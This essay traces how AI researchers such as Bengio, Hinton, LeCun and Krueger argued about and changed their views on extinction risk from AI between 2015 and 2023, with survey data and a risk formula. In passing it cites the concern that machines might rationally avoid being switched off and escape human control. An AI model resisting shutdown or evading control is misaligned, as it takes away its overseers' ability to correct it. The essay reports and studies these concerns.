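In June 2016 Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in a New York Times essay called "Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem" that worry about an existential threat was a distraction from discrimination that machine learning systems were already causing. One example was software that American courts used to predict reoffending. A ProPublica investigation reported that it wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk about twice as often as white ones. Crawford suggested that the wealthy white men who dominated the debate might see a superintelligent predator as the greatest threat because the existing harms did not fall on them.

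Ng had a similar complaint about jobs. He wrote that fear of killer AI was leading policymakers to spend resources on "a phantom", and Stanford GSB (2017) reported his view that hype about evil AI was being used to whitewash the displacement of workers. Zador and LeCun listed weapons, unemployment and inequality among the dangers that fear of a Terminator drew attention away from.

Crawford's examples were real, and they affected people who had little say in the design of these systems. But talk of extinction is a distraction only if it takes attention or money away from other problems. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich published three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence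 about public concern, but it doesn't show how governments and funders divide their money.

The competition is more obvious for individual researchers, since a doctoral student can write only one thesis. But nearly all AI researchers were working on neither long-term safety nor bias. By a rough and probably generous estimate, long-term safety made up well under 1 per cent of AI research between 2017 and 2022, so it cannot have drawn many people away from studying bias.

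The distraction argument also relies on the sceptics' other arguments. Attention to a real and fairly near danger is not a distraction, and Ng could call the danger a phantom only because he thought it was hundreds of years away. His version of the argument has weakened along with the case that the danger is distant. Crawford's point about whose problems get attention does not depend on any date and still applies.

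### Why scepticism lasted

People who worried about AI often attributed their colleagues' doubts to pride and self-interest. Deep learning researchers had spent years defending an unfashionable method, and it had just begun to bring them prizes, students and large salaries, so they had reason to resist the idea that its success might be a disaster. Among the sceptics, LeCun ran a laboratory at Facebook and Ng ran research at Baidu.

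These motives may well have affected who listened, but they do not affect whether the sceptics were right. The same reasoning could be used against the other side, since MIRI would have had no purpose if advanced AI were harmless. Self-interest also does not predict opinions very well. The founders of DeepMind had as much to gain from AI as LeCun did, and they took the danger seriously.

The association with science fiction is better documented. Brooks opened his 2014 article with a list of films, beginning with *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In The A.V. Club's *Facebook's AI head wants us to stop worrying about Terminators*, LeCun complained that press articles about AI used to always carry a picture of the Terminator. MIRI thought each side was stereotyping the other, with AI researchers cast as mad scientists and their critics as ignorant technophobes. Even Aaronson, who by 2026 believed that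 Eliezer Yudkowsky had been right about the century's greatest challenge, agreed that Yudkowsky came across as a messianic prophet and the people around him as a cult.

In the 2016 survey, researchers described what they thought were the public's most important misunderstandings of AI research. AI Impacts sorted 74 written answers into categories, and some answers fitted more than one.

| Misunderstanding | Answers |
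|---|---|
| Underestimating how far away AGI is at the current rate | 13 |
| Thinking AI will control people or be in conflict with them | 11 |
| Overestimating the state of the art in other ways | 10 |
| Underestimating the distance to general, open-ended abilities | 9 |
| Being too influenced by fiction | 7 |
| Expecting AI to be human-like or sentient | 6 |
| Overestimating how far away strong AI is | 2 |

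The three categories about exaggerated progress appear 32 times, and the opposite error only twice. In 2016 many respondents were probably right about the newspapers they had in mind. But their field's forecast for theorems was about 40 years too late, so on that subject at least, the public's supposedly exaggerated view was more accurate than the experts' view. Fiction came up in fewer than one answer in ten, which suggests that the sceptics' main complaint was about timing.

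In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field considered a simpler explanation for the disagreement, that doubters had never met the arguments. His 111 respondents, about 10 per cent of the people he emailed, were mostly academics. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that most goals create incentives to pursue the same intermediate aims, or had heard only the name. Twenty-one per cent knew it well or fairly well. Yet 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Forty-two per cent thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, so at least 19 per cent held both views.

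People who knew the term were less likely to believe that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Field concluded that some scepticism might come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. But the correlation was only −0.30, so familiarity accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in answers (0.3² = 0.09). The roughly ten safety researchers in the sample probably produced part of that correlation, because they knew the vocabulary from their jobs and worried far more than the rest.

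Doubt may also cause unfamiliarity, because people seldom read the literature on a subject they consider silly. In Field's own data, respondents who knew more about Markov random fields, a fairly advanced topic in machine learning, were more likely to call AGI too far away to worry about (a correlation of 0.28). A sceptic could likewise conclude, on almost equally strong evidence, that worry comes from not knowing enough machine learning.

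Field tested whether reading the arguments changed people's opinions. Respondents rated nine statements before and after reading one of four short texts, including Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine" and, for comparison, a news article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance. Only 87 people, about 22 per text, got past the reading, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Gates had explained the same ideas to researchers at much greater length in 2022, and they were still divided, which suggests that many sceptics had heard the argument and found it unconvincing.

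## Researchers who changed their minds

Yoshua Bengio heard the case for worrying about advanced AI for about eight years before it alarmed him. He leads a large deep learning group in Montreal, and in 2018 he shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. He played down fears of superintelligence in 2015, but in 2023 he signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Several interviews and one public debate survive from the years in between, so readers can check some of what he and others now remember against them.

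### Sixty-six replies in Montreal

David Krueger joined Bengio's group as a master's student in 2013, already worried that AI might cause human extinction. He had wondered whether the experts knew a good reason not to worry or were looking forward to machines replacing people, but he recalls that most of them had not thought about it. When a labmate asked over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI arrived, Krueger said it would devour the planet, and the others looked at him as if he were mad.

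In January 2015, soon after the Future of Life Institute's open letter, the argument moved to the group's mailing list. By Krueger's account, Bengio had dismissed fears about AI on Radio-Canada, and he sent the list the interview along with an article. Krueger remembers the article as criticising the letter, but *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (Popular Science, 2015) called the letter "remarkably even-handed" and attacked the journalists who had reported it as a warning of doom. The article can be identified because Krueger's email from the time quotes its closing update.

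Bengio signed the letter. Because it avoided alarm, signing it was consistent with circulating an article that mocked alarm. In that article, Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel, said superintelligence was "not that big of a worry for us" and that defining the problem was a job for "a few people".

Krueger replied to the list that he agreed more with the alarmists. He thought the research priorities published with the letter lacked urgency, probably on purpose, to win wider support. He also quoted a passage from them on machines that would rationally avoid being switched off. The email drew 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio.

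Krueger has published his opening email but not Bengio's answers. His most vivid memory of their arguments in person is of Bengio pointing out that whales have bigger brains than humans but are not superintelligent. That may not have been Bengio's best point, since people tend to remember their opponents' worst ones. But Bengio replied eleven times to a student, which suggests he thought the question was worth some of his time.

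### A valid concern for other people

Krueger recalls that Bengio softened fairly quickly. By about 2016, Bengio accepted that the concern was valid and that a few people should probably work on it, but he thought other problems were more pressing.

In a January 2016 interview, *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, Bengio told Knight (2016) that some people were "grossly overestimating" the field's progress and that its machines were still "dumb". He said that learning systems did improve themselves, but very slowly and only in specialised ways. He was more worried about military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs than about a takeover. But when Knight asked whether it was still important to think about the eventual consequences of AI, Bengio answered "Absolutely". A few years later, a Gulf News profile described him as more upbeat than Hawking or Musk.

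By 2019 Bengio knew Russell's argument well enough to put it to LeCun and summarise both sides, in the Facebook exchange reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He liked Russell's idea of making machines uncertain about what people want, and wrote that it was "not too early to start thinking about these issues". He added his own worry that one foolish or greedy person might release a dangerous system even if everyone else knew how to build safe ones. But he did not expect such machines any time soon.

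Yoshua Bengio read Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* before it was published in 2019. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (August 2023), he wrote that he had understood the book's argument intellectually but hadn't digested what it meant for his own career. At the time, he still expected human-level AI to be decades or centuries away and to work quite differently from existing systems, so designing safeguards for it seemed hard. He kept working on how to get neural networks to reason, "somehow looking the other way".

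By 2019 Bengio had argued with a worried student, read the campaign's best-known book by an AI researcher, and shared in a large grant from Open Philanthropy. This persuaded him that AI safety was a respectable subject, but he did not change what he worked on.

### What ChatGPT changed

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures. He found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it handled language. GPT-4 followed in March 2023 and was visibly better at reasoning. He thought the design had probably not changed fundamentally, and that the improvement came from more computing power and from longer training or better data. Yet several researchers, including Bengio in his papers, had argued that reasoning needed an ingredient that was still missing.

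He had spent over two years on a training method that might supply that ingredient. If scale alone had achieved so much, the remaining gap could close quickly. He cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence.

In spring 2023, Yoshua Bengio signed an open letter calling for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. By his account, he then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. A year later, he wrote in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that he had learned a lot more about the subject since taking a public stand. The order of events suggests that alarm about timing, rather than a new safety argument, prompted his change of mind, and that he studied the problem properly afterward.

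His reasons were partly personal. In a later talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said he had known some of the arguments from books and conversations but had not taken them seriously until he thought about his family's future. He had a 20-month-old grandchild when he wrote the August essay. He told The New Yorker Radio Hour that it is more comfortable to believe your work is good for humanity than to think it could be very destructive.

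A formula he published in 2023 helps to show how argument and technical progress combined. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, asked readers to estimate four probabilities. *A* is the chance that people will know within ten years how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford. If they do, *B* is the chance that someone will order it to do something catastrophic, and *C* is the chance that someone will make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. *D* is the chance that existing defences would then prevent a catastrophe. Roughly,

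risk = *A* × [1 − (1 − *B*) × (1 − *C*)] × (1 − *D*)

Suppose *B* and *C* are both 20 per cent, so the part in square brackets is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36. The table uses invented inputs to show the risk for two people who disagree about defences, before and after they learn that superhuman AI may be close.

| View of existing defences | AI probably distant (*A* = 5%) | AI possibly close (*A* = 50%) |
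|---|---|---|
| They will almost certainly work (*D* = 99%) | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| They may well fail (*D* = 50%) | 0.9% | 9% |

The news about timing multiplies both people's estimates of the risk by ten, but only the person who already doubted the defences ends up with a frightening number. Before 2023, Bengio was roughly in that person's position. He had written in 2019 that it was not clear people could handle a machine with the wrong values, but he thought such machines were far off until ChatGPT made them seem closer. On this account, argument and technology each mattered only because of the other, so it makes no sense to attribute 30 per cent of his change of mind to argument and the rest to technology.

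Russell says the case for concern "isn't about imminence", according to *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. Logically, he is right, since a badly specified objective is dangerous whenever the machine arrives. But for Bengio, imminence turned the problem from a valid concern into a reason to change his own work.

### Hinton and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton announced in May 2023, at 75, that he was leaving Google. Sara Brown of the MIT Sloan School of Management reported that he was leaving partly because of his age and partly because he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence. In The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*, he said he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat". He was shocked by PaLM, a Google language model that could explain why a joke was funny.

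Hinton gave the New Zealand broadcaster RNZ (2024) a somewhat different account. He said that at the beginning of 2023, while trying to make AI use less energy, he realised that digital networks might be better than brains because they can share what they learn. In his August essay, Bengio credits Hinton with this argument and puts human speech at 39 bits a second. At that speed, reading aloud the 16 trillion bits in a network with a trillion adjustable 16-bit numbers would take about 13,000 years, whereas a connection of 100 gigabits a second could copy them in under three minutes.

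This argument is about how capable digital machines could become and has little to do with faulty objectives or off switches. Hinton says he reached it through his own engineering work. He had signed the 2015 open letter, so he knew that some colleagues took safety seriously, but he gives earlier outreach even less credit than Bengio does.

Bengio and Hinton were both reacting to the same generation of language models, so their cases are hardly independent evidence of what changes researchers' minds. Neither has gone back to his old view. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Hinton puts the chance of AI causing human extinction at 10 to 20 per cent. That same month, in *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026), Bengio called recent cybersecurity incidents a real-world preview of losing control of AI.

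LeCun had won the same prize, signed the same 2015 letter and heard the argument from Russell directly. "It's not that I don't understand it", he wrote in the 2019 debate. He thought that anyone clever enough to build a superintelligent machine would also give it safeguards. This puts him in the top row of the table, where better AI makes much less difference. He then saw the same language models as Bengio and Hinton. By July 2024 he and Bengio had debated many times, and Bengio reported that their views were still very different on some issues.

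### From polite indifference to a public statement

Krueger recalls that open mockery gave way to politeness around 2016, and that he found the politeness almost stranger. If he asked people at a conference whether they worried that AI might kill everyone, they would say not really, and that they mostly thought about their own speciality. He felt they were treating him like a cult member, changing the subject to avoid hearing his beliefs.

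These are the recollections of a committed campaigner. According to Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, Krueger thinks human extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course. But he made a similar complaint at the time. In April 2023, he wrote in *Facing ai extinction* that many AI researchers still downplayed the danger, and asked why more experts were not speaking up.

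On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit directed by Dan Hendrycks, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named Hinton and Bengio first among the signatories, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) counted more than 350 signatories.

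Krueger says he initiated the statement. CNN (2023) reported a tweet that supports his recollection, in which Hendrycks said, the day the statement came out, that Krueger had first proposed it.

Unlike the 2015 letter, the new statement mentioned extinction. But it was easy to sign in one respect, because it gave no probability or date. Someone who thought the risk was 1 per cent could agree with all of it. Hassabis and some others had taken the danger seriously for years, so their signatures did not show a change of mind.

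Some other signatories may have been worried for years without saying so. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a line from the statement's preamble that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks. Bengio told University Affairs that many people had been worried but kept quiet for fear of being judged. That would help explain why so many prominent researchers spoke up within a few months while the typical conference author's estimate of the risk stayed at 5 per cent.

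### Wasted effort or preparation?

A sceptic about the campaign could say that a decade of outreach achieved little with the people who mattered most, and that language models then changed their minds in a few months. Bengio's own account gives this view a lot of support, and Hinton's gives it more. Even Krueger's case partly fits. He had come across the arguments as an undergraduate but thought human-level AI was at least a century away until late 2012, when he took Hinton's online course on neural networks and saw that deep learning worked.

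Krueger's case also suggests that the outreach was useful for introducing people to the risks before they took an interest in deep learning. Thousands of others became interested at about the same time as Krueger, and most did not conclude that humanity was in danger. Krueger did because he already had a reason to think that success might be a problem.

Something similar seems to have happened to Bengio ten years later. Once alarmed, he could draw on work that others had already done. In his August essay, he urged the field to discuss the question "what if we succeed?", which was the title of Russell's panel in Beijing in 2013. He thanked Krueger in the essay, along with Sören Mindermann, a co-author of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. His FAQ borrows an example about fossil fuel companies from *Human Compatible*. When he was ready to warn the public about extinction,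 a former student had already proposed a suitable sentence. A safety organisation founded before ChatGPT's release published the statement six months to the day after that release.

That is fairly good evidence that the campaign supplied arguments and contacts to at least one very influential person. But Bengio spent those years trying to make machines reason, so this was a much smaller success than the campaigners had wanted. They had hoped that researchers would start working on safety before machines became capable.

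Bengio and Hinton are also not representative of the rest of the field. People know their stories because they changed their minds and were already famous. A researcher who read Russell's book, tried ChatGPT and went back to work on image compression would have had no reason to write an essay about it, and no journalist would have asked for an interview. LeCun was not persuaded, and his position is well known only because he was famous too.

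Researchers' memories of their earlier views are also imperfect evidence. During 2023 Bengio described his earlier forecast for human-level AI as "decades to centuries", as 20 to 100 years and as maybe 50 years. These are roughly compatible, but they differ enough to show that he was reconstructing an impression. People who describe changing their minds may also exaggerate how blind they were before. The 2016 interview and the 2019 debate are safer evidence because they predate Bengio's change of mind, and in both he was more open to the concern than "looking the other way" suggests.

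It is hard to know what Bengio would have done in 2023 if nobody had spent the previous decade arguing with him. He might have worked out the danger himself within weeks, as Hinton partly did, or he might equally have seen ChatGPT as a triumph for the method he had defended since the 1980s. Finding out would require a comparison group of machine learning researchers who saw the same language models but had never heard of Bostrom or Russell, and by 2023 few such people were left among the field's leaders.
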